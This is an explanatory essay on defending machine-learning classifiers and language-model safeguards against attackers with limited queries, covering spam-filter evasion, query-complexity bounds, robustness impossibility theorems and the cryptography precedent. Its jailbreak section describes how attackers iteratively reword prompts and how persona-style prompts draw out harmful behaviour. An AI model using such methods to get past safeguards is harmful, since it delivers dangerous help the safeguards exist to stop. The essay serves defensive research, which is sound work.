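# Defending AI models against attackers with a limited number of queries

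## What does it mean to defend against an attacker with limited queries?

An attacker who looks for a machine-learning model's mistakes can usually find some. Much of the research on defending models assumes that this attacker knows everything about the model and has as much computing power as the attack takes. Other research assumes an attacker who knows less and has to learn about the model by using it. Each input the attacker sends, together with the model's answer, is a query. A provider who runs a model as an online service can count queries, charge for them and cut off users who send too many. A defence that works only against attackers with few queries might therefore be worth having, even where no defence works against an attacker with unlimited resources.

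### A spam filter as an example

The theory was developed mainly for classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. A simple filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word appears mostly in spam and negative if it appears mostly in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If all possible messages are represented as points in a space, the decision boundary is the surface where the filter's answer changes. For this filter, the boundary consists of the messages whose total equals the threshold.

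An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In an image, the change can be too faint for a person to see. The easy way to change a spam email is to add words with negative weights, which lowers its total spam score without altering the sales pitch.

How a spammer chooses which words to add depends on what they know about the filter. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and "black-box" when the attacker knows little or nothing about it but can send it queries. A white-box spammer would look through the filter's weights and pick the words with the most negative ones. A black-box spammer can open an account that the filter protects, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive.

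Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how much those test messages help a spammer. They trained a filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled, then worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Without queries, the spammer has to guess which words to add. The best guess they tried was to add words that are common in news articles and rare in spam, which took 112 words.

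A spammer who can query the filter needs to add fewer good words than one who guesses. The spammer takes one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The resulting message is just on the spam side of the boundary, so adding a single good word can get it through. The spammer then tries dictionary words on it one by one and keeps those that get it delivered. This attack used 3,083 queries and reduced the number of words needed to 59. A longer version also ranks the good words by testing which of them can outweigh a known spammy word, and it used 61,982 queries to reduce the number to 29. A second type of filter, which was more accurate to begin with, resisted guessing slightly better, requiring 149 words, but was much more vulnerable to queries. The spammer needed only 20 words after 4,262 queries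 and 9 after 68,987.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) points out that cutting off all feedback to the spammer trivially defeats the query-based attacks. It does not stop the 112-word guess. In this example, a query limit makes an attack take more effort, and whether that is enough to deter the spammer depends on what the spammer stands to gain. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

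### From black-box to white-box access

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. They measured the difficulty of an attack by the number of queries it takes, showed that some classifiers can be defeated with a reasonable number, and ended by asking which cases are provably hard.

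Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, study that question more generally. They treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries allowed. With each answer, the attacker learns a little more about where the decision boundary lies. As the number of queries goes to infinity, the attacker comes to know the classifier's answer to every possible input, which is all a white-box attacker needs to find adversarial examples. The spammer whose list shrinks from 112 words to 59 and then to 29 is moving along this scale. Głuch and Urbanke ask how many queries an attacker needs to be at least half as successful as a white-box attacker.

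The query-bounded attacker may make at most *q* queries and may choose each one based on earlier answers. It has unlimited computation and fully knows the task, the correct answer for every input and the algorithm that trained the model. It doesn't know the particular examples in the training set or any random choices made during training. The whole approach depends on keeping these hidden, because an attacker who had both could rerun the training and study an exact copy of the model without making a single query.

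For some tasks, theorists have shown that it is impossible or infeasible to produce an accurate model that is secure against an unbounded attacker. Głuch and Urbanke suggest that such a task may still be defensible against a query-bounded attacker. Both can be true because an adversarial example can exist without the attacker being able to find it. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) draw the same distinction in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, and note that theoretical work had focused on whether adversarial examples exist.

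Suppose that every filter that could be trained for a task has blind spots, but that their location depends on chance details of the training data. An attacker who knows the filter completely can exploit them immediately, but any other attacker has to use queries to find them. This argument depends on the blind spots differing between filters. If all filters for the task shared the same ones, an attacker could train their own filter, find its blind spots, and use them against the real target on the first attempt.

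Głuch and Urbanke write only that a defence "might be possible". They work out concrete cases for two simple learning methods on two artificial tasks, so the claim is best read as a research strategy supported by some early theorems.

### The precedent from cryptography

Cryptography is a well-known case where the same strategy succeeded. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy to mean that intercepting an encrypted message does not help an eavesdropper guess its content. He proved that this requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

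Leo Reyzin's lecture notes, *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, give a short proof that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. If no key could have turned a particular message into the encrypted text that an eavesdropper sees, the eavesdropper can rule that message out and has learned something. Perfect secrecy therefore requires that every message match the text under some key. Each key turns the text back into only one message, so every message needs a different key. A 128-bit key cannot perfectly hide a 1,000-bit message, because there are only 2^128 keys for 2^1000 messages. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation could try all the keys and see which results make sense.

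Short keys protect most of the world's communication. Shannon called this protection "practical secrecy" and measured it by the work needed to break a cipher. The key to a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another fits on a slip of paper, and Shannon regarded it as small, but there are 26! possible keys, a 27-digit number. About 30 letters of intercepted English normally leave only one solution, so in principle an attacker can recover the message. But a machine trying one key every microsecond would need, on Shannon's estimate, about three trillion years to reach the right one. AES is the most widely used modern cipher in which sender and receiver share a key, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The post's new attack on AES works only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one.

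In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) applied the precedent to machine learning. They constructed a learning task and a classifier that an attacker with unlimited computation can fool but one with realistic computation cannot, unless standard cryptographic assumptions fail. They limit the attacker's computation, as cryptography does, whereas Głuch and Urbanke limit queries, and this difference affects how much reassurance the precedent offers.

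The cost of machines and time limits a codebreaker's computation, so nobody has to enforce that limit. But a cipher that relies on it can fail if someone finds a shortcut. Shannon warned that a designer must be sure no method breaks the system easily. The letter-swapping cipher fails this test, because a simple count of letter frequencies removes almost half of the uncertainty about the key. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, although the newer post-quantum standards do not share them. A proved minimum number of queries holds even against an attacker with unlimited computation, so neither a faster machine nor a cleverer algorithm can undermine it, but somebody has to enforce the limit on queries.

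Queries are much more powerful than blind guesses at a key. Shannon calculated that if each test ruled out half the remaining keys, a codebreaker would find the right one among 26! possible keys in 88 tests. Good ciphers don't allow such tests. An attacker who can query a model may be able to run roughly this kind of test, so a hundred well-chosen queries could reveal a secret that would take trillions of years to guess blindly.

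### Queries, computation and knowledge

An attacker may be limited in queries, computation and knowledge of the model, and these limits are largely independent. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, gives the example of someone who writes malware to evade a victim's detection system but cannot query that system at all. Another attacker may have the model on their own hardware, inside a secure enclave that hides its contents from the machine's owner. This attacker can make unlimited queries but cannot see the model's parameters.

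| Attacker | Queries | Computation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded attacker | No limit | No limit | The complete model |
| Query-bounded attacker in Głuch and Urbanke | At most *q* | No limit | The task and the training algorithm, without the training set or random choices |
| Attacker in Garg and colleagues | As many as the computation allows | Polynomial time, the usual theoretical stand-in for "feasible" | The classifier's answers |
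| Spammer in Lowd and Meek | None, thousands or tens of thousands | Modest | Word lists and sample messages, without the filter's weights |

An attacker can often make up for a shortage of one resource with another. Knowledge is the most direct substitute for queries. Once a provider publishes a model's weights, a query limit on the provider's own service protects very little. Computation can also help an attacker get more out of a small number of queries. In one kind of attack that guided Głuch and Urbanke's definition, the attacker uses the target's answers to train a substitute model, then searches the substitute for adversarial examples, many of which also fool the original. A limit of 1,000 queries therefore means little unless we also specify what the attacker already knows and can do with the answers.

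### Jailbreaks and safeguards

Głuch and Urbanke wrote about classifiers, but a language model returns text instead of a label. Their idea applies most naturally to a model's safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop it from giving harmful help. The attack is a jailbreak, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes as a manipulation of the prompt that bypasses safety measures and draws out an objectionable response. For any harmful request, some wordings lead to a refusal and others to an answer, so there is a boundary of sorts between them. A user with ordinary chat access can search for a wording that gets an answer much as the spammer did, by trying a prompt, reading the reply and revising the prompt.

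The theorems' setting differs from jailbreaking a language model, mostly in ways that favour the attacker. The theorems allow only changes within a set distance of the original input, but a jailbreak can be any text that gets the desired help. The spam filter's reply is one bit, delivered or blocked, while a language model may return several paragraphs with hints about what nearly worked. Głuch and Urbanke count an attack as successful only if it works on a large share of the vulnerable inputs, but one jailbreak for one dangerous request may be enough to do serious harm.

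Some research on language models treats the attacker's budget as a variable. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) reports how much risk remains after a defence when the attacker has 4, 8 or 16 probes for selecting an attack. There are also formal guarantees, such as the one for SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random changes to the characters of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* found that success rates decay gradually instead, and replaced the assumption with a probabilistic one. Both versions describe how fragile an attack prompt is, but neither gives a minimum number of queries needed to find a sturdier one.

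### What a guarantee would need

A guarantee based on limited queries needs a proved minimum number of queries below which no attacker can succeed reliably. Experiments with attacks cannot establish this minimum, because it has to cover every possible attack, including those nobody has invented. Only a proof can do that. Lowd and Meek's 3,083 queries were enough for one attack, the simpler of their two methods often found 100 useful words with fewer than 1,000, and a better method might need fewer still. NIST reports that no such information-theoretic security proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms.

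The provider also needs a way to keep the attacker below the minimum number of queries an attack requires. In *Classifier Evasion* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues argued that a proved lower bound on queries would be significant evidence of security, but that realistic bounds on how many queries an adversary can make are also needed. They noted that spammers open several webmail accounts to get around the cost of querying. A cap on each account therefore doesn't limit the total number of queries such an attacker can make.

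The larger the proved minimum number of queries, the less the defence depends on the provider enforcing a query limit. Głuch and Urbanke imagine a defence that could wrap around any classifier and force the attacker to make a number of queries exponential in the number of input dimensions, which they think would arguably solve the problem of adversarial examples. With 100 dimensions and a minimum of 2^100, the attacker would need about 10^30 queries, far more than any service could answer, so the provider would not need to enforce a limit. With a minimum of a few thousand, the guarantee would depend on the provider's ability to recognise that queries spread over many accounts, and perhaps many weeks, all come from the same attacker.

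## Why is an unbounded attacker thought impossible to stop?

In arguing for query limits, Głuch and Urbanke cite three papers on tasks where producing a model that is both accurate and robust is impossible or infeasible. A robust model still answers correctly when an attacker changes the input by up to a set distance. Better training can't help if no such model exists, but a new training method might succeed if one exists and is only infeasible to find.

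In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) list four possible reasons why every known classification algorithm was vulnerable. Perhaps no robust classifier exists, or finding one takes too much training data, or too much computation, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet. They think a shortage of data is an unlikely reason, because they proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify it, given unlimited time to search.

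### Errors close to almost every input

The most general argument that robust models do not exist comes from geometry. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that isn't very small, a property called concentration of measure. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this property to prove that some classification problems always have adversarial examples.

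Take a sphere of radius 1 and a region that covers its southern half. On an ordinary sphere, 45% of all points are more than 0.1 away from that region, measured along the surface. In *n* dimensions, the share of points farther away than a distance ε is at most √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2). For 3,000 dimensions and a distance of 0.1, the exponent is about −15, so the share is at most one point in five million. The share is so small because the squares of a point's coordinates have to add up to 1. With 3,000 coordinates, a typical one is only about 0.018, and a point's distance from the equator is roughly the size of a single coordinate. A point 0.1 from the equator is therefore more than five times as far away as usual.

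Any region that covers at least half the sphere, whatever its shape, has at least as many points near it as the half-sphere does. If a classifier divides the sphere among two or more classes, at least one class gets half the sphere or less, so the other labels cover at least half. If the inputs in that class are spread evenly over the sphere, almost all of them are either already misclassified or within 0.1 of a point with a different label.

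Real inputs may instead be concentrated in a small part of the space, which weakens the guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues therefore multiply the maximum share of safe points by the ratio of the class's peak density to the density of an even spread. If that ratio is 1,000, at most 0.02% of inputs are safe. If it is more than about five million, the theorem gives no guarantee. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) likewise states that the probability of an adversarial example approaches 1 as the dimension grows, provided that the peak density stays bounded.

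Under this theorem, any change of label also counts as a success for the attacker, even when the label ought to change. If the true classes are the two halves of the sphere, a perfect classifier has "adversarial examples" near almost every point, although it labels all of them correctly. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, avoid this problem by requiring that the classifier misclassify the changed input. They start from the region where the classifier makes errors and apply concentration twice. Suppose this region covers 1% of the 3,000-dimensional sphere. By the bound above, at least half the sphere lies within about 0.053 of it, and a second step of the same size reaches 99% of the sphere. An attacker who can move inputs by about 0.11 can therefore raise the error rate from 1% to 99%.

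Mahloujifar and colleagues prove this kind of result for any concentrated space. If an input consists of *n* independent parts, for example, the attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of them. For data like this, no classifier is robust unless it makes almost no errors on unaltered inputs, and no amount of training data or computation would help. The theorem shows that errors are nearby but doesn't give an attacker a way to find them.

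It is unclear how far any of this applies to photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and their peak density could be enormous. Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width of the images doubles the change needed to fool every possible classifier. Since the enlarged images are also twice as large by the same measure of distance, higher dimension alone does not make defence harder.

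They then compared the enlarged digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool, which they attribute at least partly to the greater variety of images within each class. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the dataset, the attacker's strength and the distance measure.

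Two later papers support the view that the theorems may not apply to real data. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if a large share of the data's probability lies in a small volume, which is plausible for images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates from samples how strongly real datasets show the concentration effect, and finds that it cannot be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, so more robust classifiers may be possible.

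### Accuracy at the expense of robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a constructed task where a model has to give up some accuracy to become robust. The correct label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each a random number that leans very slightly towards the label.

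Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a lean of 0.03. Each is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses the lean, and a classifier that relies on the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1.

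A better classifier can't avoid this conflict. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has to get at least four-fifths of those cases right, and it can do so only by following the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. The attacker takes inputs whose strong feature is correct and shifts the weak features until the inputs look just like cases where the strong feature is wrong. The classifier then follows the weak features and gets most of these inputs wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and that one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%. Even infinite training data wouldn't remove the conflict, because it is a property of the task.

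A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues rule out a classifier that is both robust and more than 99% accurate, but the developer of a safeguard might happily give up four percentage points of accuracy for robustness.

### Robust models that nobody can find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn study tasks where a robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to learn. They consider learning algorithms that use only averages over the training data, such as how often a feature occurs together with a label, and never look at individual examples. Theorists call a request for such an average a "statistical query", which is unrelated to an attacker's queries to a model. Most known learning algorithms fit this description, including the gradient descent used to train neural networks, but nearest-neighbour methods do not, because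 they label an input by looking up the most similar training examples.

They found a task on which robust learning is much harder than ordinary learning for this class of algorithms. An efficient algorithm can learn a simple linear rule that classifies ordinary inputs well. A classifier that withstands large changes to the input also exists, and a modest number of examples contain enough information to identify it. But an algorithm that works from averages needs exponentially many averages to find a classifier that withstands even small changes.

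*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to every efficient learning algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Each input is a long string of bits. In one class the bits are truly random, and in the other they come from a generator whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know two secret prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart efficiently, even after an attacker has made very large changes to the input. The training examples contain enough information to identify the right classifier, but a learning algorithm would have to break the generator to find it.

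As described so far, the task is hard even without an attacker. The construction therefore adds one more number to each input that reveals the label, which makes ordinary classification easy. A learner can use this number to classify perfectly, but an attacker can erase it with a small change. The learner then has only the remaining bits, from which it cannot predict the label better than chance.

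In an intermediate case, a robust classifier exists but takes too much computation to run. The same paper gives an example based on an ordinary pseudorandom generator, one with no secret that would make the classes easy to separate. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) proves that some tasks have efficient classifiers and robust classifiers, but none that is both efficient and robust.

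These results show that it can be infeasible to produce a robust model, but they are poor evidence that a query limit would help. In the cryptographic task, the attacker knows in advance which number to erase, so the attack takes no queries. Erasing that number makes any efficiently learned classifier wrong on about half of all inputs, which is roughly the success rate that Głuch and Urbanke require of an attack. The earlier task from Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn uses the same giveaway number and has the same weakness. In the task from Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker pushes every weak feature away from the correct label, which works on any accurate classifier.

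In all three papers that Głuch and Urbanke cite for their premise, an attacker who knows the task can succeed without querying the model. Concentration of measure suits their proposal better, because it guarantees errors near almost every input but does not determine their locations, which can differ between trained models.

### Prompts that draw out unlikely behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known impossibility result for language models. In their framework, if a model has any chance at all of behaving in a certain way, some prompt will make it behave that way. Training that makes a harmful behaviour rare without removing it would then always leave a jailbreak.

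The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Before any prompt, the ill-behaved source has a small but nonzero weight α. Wolf and colleagues assume that this source behaves badly after every possible prompt. They also assume that its sentences always stay distinguishable from those of the well-behaved source, with each sentence providing on average at least β of evidence about which source produced it.

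Under these assumptions, an attacker can write a prompt in the style of the ill-behaved source. Each sentence in that style multiplies the odds in favour of that source by roughly e^β, so the model increasingly continues the text as that source would. The attacker needs at most (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β sentences to bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved source's, where behaviour is measured on a scale from −1 to +1.

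The required prompts can be very short. For Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With the values least favourable to the attacker, 30 and 5, and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of seven sentences for a behaviour whose initial weight is about one in ten trillion. If the provider generates 1,000 responses and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs one or two more sentences. Placing a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's prompt increases the required length in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation the attacker has to write more, because each refusal is evidence for the well-behaved source.

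Wolf and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. They trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable, then prompted the original with sentences sampled from the copy. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, as the theory predicted, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

The proof relies mostly on the assumption that part of the model is persistently ill-behaved. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and produces a harmful sentence at random once in a million sentences. Harmful behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem does not cover this model, because no part of it behaves badly all the time. It also does not cover a model that can drop a bad persona halfway through a conversation or disregard suspicious parts of a prompt.

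Real language models depend heavily on context, and jailbreaks that ask a model to play a villain seem to work much as the theorem describes. But Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two sources from a real model, so they used a retrained copy as a stand-in. They leave open how well real models fit the description.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion by applying the geometric argument to the probabilities of a model's possible answers. They assume that the model can still give harmful answers after safety training, and that an attacker can reword a request to shift these probabilities towards harmful answers by a certain amount. Unless the training has made the model extremely safe, such a shift is very likely to be enough to jailbreak it. The assumption about rewording leaves out much of the attacker's difficulty, since most of the work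 of jailbreaking is finding the right wording.

Neither result gives a minimum number of queries. Wolf and colleagues measure the length of a single prompt, and an attacker who can write suitable sentences unaided might need only one query. They mention a cap on prompt length as a theoretical possibility, which would defend against their attack more directly than a cap on queries. Su and colleagues count a model as jailbroken once the probability of a harmful answer reaches a threshold *p*, so the attacker may have to send the successful prompt about 1/*p* times. With a threshold of 1%, that could mean about 100 queries even after the attacker has found the wording.

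### Human vision and the record of tested systems

These theorems apply only to constructed tasks, to data spread out in a particular way, or to models with a particular structure, so none of them shows that robust image recognition or a robust language model is impossible. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn point to human vision as evidence that robust image classifiers exist, since people recognise objects with few errors and are rarely fooled by small changes to an image.

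Tsipras and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison. People are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. In that case, human vision would be trading accuracy for robustness, like the classifier with 95% accuracy. Human vision is also imperfect evidence about unbounded attackers, because nobody has a complete description of a person's visual system, so every attack on it so far has been black-box. It may have adversarial examples that nobody has been able to look for.

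The case for pessimism about language models rests more on experience than on theorems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In December 2025, AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. It said again in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 17, 2026) that it had jailbroken every model it had tested. Between then and October 26, 2026, AISI published no blog post whose title announced a system that withstood its testers.

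AISI also found that some safeguards now take more time, effort and expertise to break. Its record can't prove that a secure model is impossible, because it covers only the systems that existed at the time. For a defence based on query limits, though, the record is in one way worse news than the theorems, because AISI's testers broke every system with limited time and a finite number of queries.

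## How is the number of queries an attack needs defined and proved?

A minimum number of queries means little unless we define the attacker's goal. Głuch and Urbanke define that goal for tasks with two classes, where every input has one correct label.

### Risk, adversarial risk and query complexity

A classifier's risk is the share of ordinary inputs it gets wrong. Its adversarial risk at distance ε is the share it gets wrong when an attacker can first change each input by up to ε. For example, if a spam filter misjudges 1% of messages as they arrive and 40% when an attacker can add a word of their choice to each, its risk is 1% and its adversarial risk is 40%. The definition compares the classifier's answer with the correct label of the original input, so it makes sense only if ε is too small to change the correct label.

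A query-bounded attacker can make at most *q* queries to the classifier, each revealing which of two classes it assigns to an input. The attacker may choose any input, including ones that would never occur naturally. After the last query, the attacker commits to an attack, which is a fixed rule for changing every possible input. This two-stage design is based on attacks that train a substitute model.

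The attack succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as the best possible attack on the same classifier. Against the filter with an adversarial risk of 40%, it has to fool the filter on at least 20% of messages. The query complexity is the smallest *q* for which some query-bounded attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 0.99. In symbols, the attacker needs

P[ AR(*f*, attack) ≥ ½ × AR(*f*, ε) ] ≥ 0.99

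where *f* is the trained classifier, AR(*f*, ε) is its adversarial risk, and AR(*f*, attack) is the share of inputs it gets wrong after the attacker's rule has changed them. The probability comes from the random draw of the training set. A more general version of the definition allows other values than ½ and 0.99, and includes any random choices the learning algorithm makes, such as a neural network's starting weights.

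The attacker first chooses a strategy, knowing the learning algorithm and the task, including how the inputs are distributed. The provider then draws a training set and trains the model. The same strategy has to work for 99% of training sets.

If the training set leaks, the query complexity of a deterministic learner falls to zero, because the attacker can rerun the training exactly. A learner that makes random choices is then protected only by those choices.

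### Why yes-or-no answers set a minimum

Głuch and Urbanke's Theorem 1 turns the attacker's uncertainty about the classifier into a minimum number of queries. Consider all the classifiers that training might produce, weighted by their probability. Any fixed attack would succeed on some share of them. Let *p* be the largest share that any fixed attack can reach, and let κ be the probability of failure that the definition allows, which is 0.01 in the basic version. The theorem states that

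*q* ≥ log2((1 − κ)/*p*)

The proof treats the attacker's strategy as a tree with the first query at the root. Each "yes" or "no" answer leads to a different branch, which has its own next query. After *q* queries there are at most 2^*q* end points, each with one fixed attack. Two classifiers that give the same answers lead the attacker to the same end point, so they face the same attack.

The attack at any one end point succeeds on a share of at most *p* of the possible classifiers, so over all end points the attacker succeeds on a share of at most 2^*q* × *p*. A successful attacker needs a share of at least 1 − κ, so 2^*q* × *p* must be at least 1 − κ. Taking logarithms gives the theorem.

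Głuch and Urbanke's own proof of the same bound uses entropy. Finding out an uncertain outcome with yes-or-no questions takes, on average, at least as many questions as the outcome has bits of entropy. This version is slightly stronger because it bounds the average number of queries in successful attacks as well as the maximum, so an attacker can't get around it by usually finishing early. Randomising doesn't help either, because a randomised attacker is a mixture of deterministic ones and can do no better than the best of them.

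Suppose the best fixed attack works on one classifier in 1,024, so *p* = 1/1,024. For a 99% chance of success (κ = 0.01), the attacker needs at least log2(0.99 × 1,024) ≈ 9.99 queries, which rounds up to 10. With *q* queries, the chance of success is at most 2^*q* × *p*, or 50% for nine queries and about 3% for five.

Theorem 1 limits lucky attacks, which the definition alone does not do. Under the definition, a model could have a very high query complexity even if some attacker breaks it 98% of the time without any queries, because 98% falls short of the required 99%. The theorem rules this out whenever *p* is small.

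### When the minimum is far below the true number

Imagine a spam filter that blocks all spam except messages containing one "magic" word, a flaw it picked up by accident in training. The magic word is equally likely to be any of the 2,048 words in a dictionary, and the attacker may add one word to each message. Adding the same word to every message works on one of the 2,048 possible filters. But an attack only has to achieve half of the best result, so the attacker can add one word to half of the messages and a different word to the rest. This works if either word is the magic one, so *p* is 2/2,048, or 1/1,024, and the attacker needs at least 10 queries.

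Ten queries are also enough if the filter passes any message that contains the magic word. The attacker sends a spam message with half the dictionary attached, learns which half contains the magic word, and repeats the test on that half. After 10 queries, only two candidates remain, and the attacker puts one in half of the messages and the other in the rest.

Now suppose the filter also blocks every message with more than one added word. The final attack adds only one word, so *p* stays the same and Theorem 1 still gives a minimum of 10 queries. But each query can now test only one word, and the attacker needs 2,026 queries to succeed 99% of the time. The theorem's minimum is far lower because it allows for an attacker who can learn a full bit from every answer. Here the attacker learns much less from most answers, because almost all of them are predictably "blocked".

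A provider can safely rely on a proven minimum that is below the true number of queries an attack needs, but a low proven minimum isn't evidence that a model is easy to attack. Głuch and Urbanke prove a minimum proportional to the number of input dimensions *d* for one of the models they study, and suspect that the true number is closer to *d*².

### What a guarantee of a million queries requires

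Each additional query that Theorem 1 guarantees requires *p* to halve, so a guarantee of a million queries requires a *p* of about 2^−1,000,000, which has roughly 301,000 zeros after the decimal point. No experiment could measure a probability that small, so a provider would have to derive it from a mathematical analysis of the training process.

The minimum number of queries that the theorem guarantees can't exceed the model's size in bits. If training can produce *N* different classifiers, at least one of them has a probability of 1/*N* or more, and the best attack on that classifier already succeeds at least that often. So *p* is at least 1/*N*, and the guaranteed minimum is at most log2 *N*. If every classifier fits in a file of *b* bits, there are at most 2^*b* of them, so the guaranteed minimum is at most *b* queries.

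A guarantee of a million queries therefore requires a file of at least 125 kilobytes, which is tiny for a neural network. It is much harder to make trained models differ in ways that make attacks fail. If the models differ in a million details but share a weakness that lets one attack work on all of them, *p* is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Higher entropy in the decision boundary, which Głuch and Urbanke recommend as a rule of thumb, therefore helps the defender only if it makes attacks fail.

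The limit on file size also applies to the defence they hope for, which would force an attacker to make exponentially many queries. With 100 dimensions and a target of 2^100 queries, Theorem 1 would need a model of about 10^29 bytes, which nobody could store. A proof for a model of realistic size would have to show that most answers reveal much less than one bit, as they do with the filter that allows only one added word.

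Any extra information lowers the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. By the same counting argument, a leak of *b* bits about the training set lowers it by at most *b*, and an answer that carries several bits, as a language model's reply can, counts as several yes-or-no answers.

### Attacking one input or the whole distribution

An attacker who cares about only one input may need far fewer queries than the query complexity suggests.

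Suppose the filter distinguishes 1,000 equally common kinds of spam, each with its own magic word chosen independently from the 2,048. The filter passes any message that contains the magic word for its kind. To do half as well as the best attack, a fixed attack has to guess about 500 of the 1,000 words correctly, which has probability below 2^−4,500. By Theorem 1, the attacker needs at least 4,500 queries to do this well. But an attacker who only needs to deliver one message can find its magic word in 11 queries by halving the dictionary each time. An attacker who only needs to get 1% of all spam through has to find ten magic words, which takes 110 queries.

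A guarantee of 4,500 queries would protect this filter against bulk spammers but give almost no protection against someone sending one fraudulent invoice. A jailbreak for a single dangerous request is a similar case. Głuch and Urbanke mention an alternative definition, the number of queries needed to attack a given input, and call it valid and interesting in its own right.

Earlier researchers had studied the single-input problem directly. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how many queries it takes to find one input that evades a classifier at close to the lowest possible cost to the attacker. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends their results from linear classifiers to any classifier in which one of the two classes is a convex region, where the straight line between any two points stays inside the region. One example is a detector that treats everything inside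 a sphere as normal and raises an alarm for anything outside it.

For this whole family, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) gives attacks whose number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. One of them needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method on linear classifiers.

The work on convex regions shows that an attacker with one target can succeed with much less than approximate knowledge of the decision boundary. These attacks do not reconstruct the boundary, which is hard to do for convex regions in general. Głuch and Urbanke's intuition that an attacker must know the boundary approximately before an attack can succeed is plausible for an attack on the whole distribution.

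Image classifiers appear to be vulnerable in the same way. *SurFree* (2021) describes an attack that uses only the classifier's top label and gradually reduces the change needed to fool it. The attack improves on earlier ones most clearly when limited to a few hundred to a thousand queries, although images have thousands of dimensions or more.

### Success relative to the best attack

Because success is relative to the best possible attack, query complexity doesn't show how vulnerable a model is. A model with an adversarial risk of 80% may have a query complexity of 100,000 even if an attacker can make it fail on 39% of inputs with ten queries, because the definition doesn't count that as success. Most providers would prefer a model with an adversarial risk of 2%, even if an attacker could find half of its weaknesses immediately.

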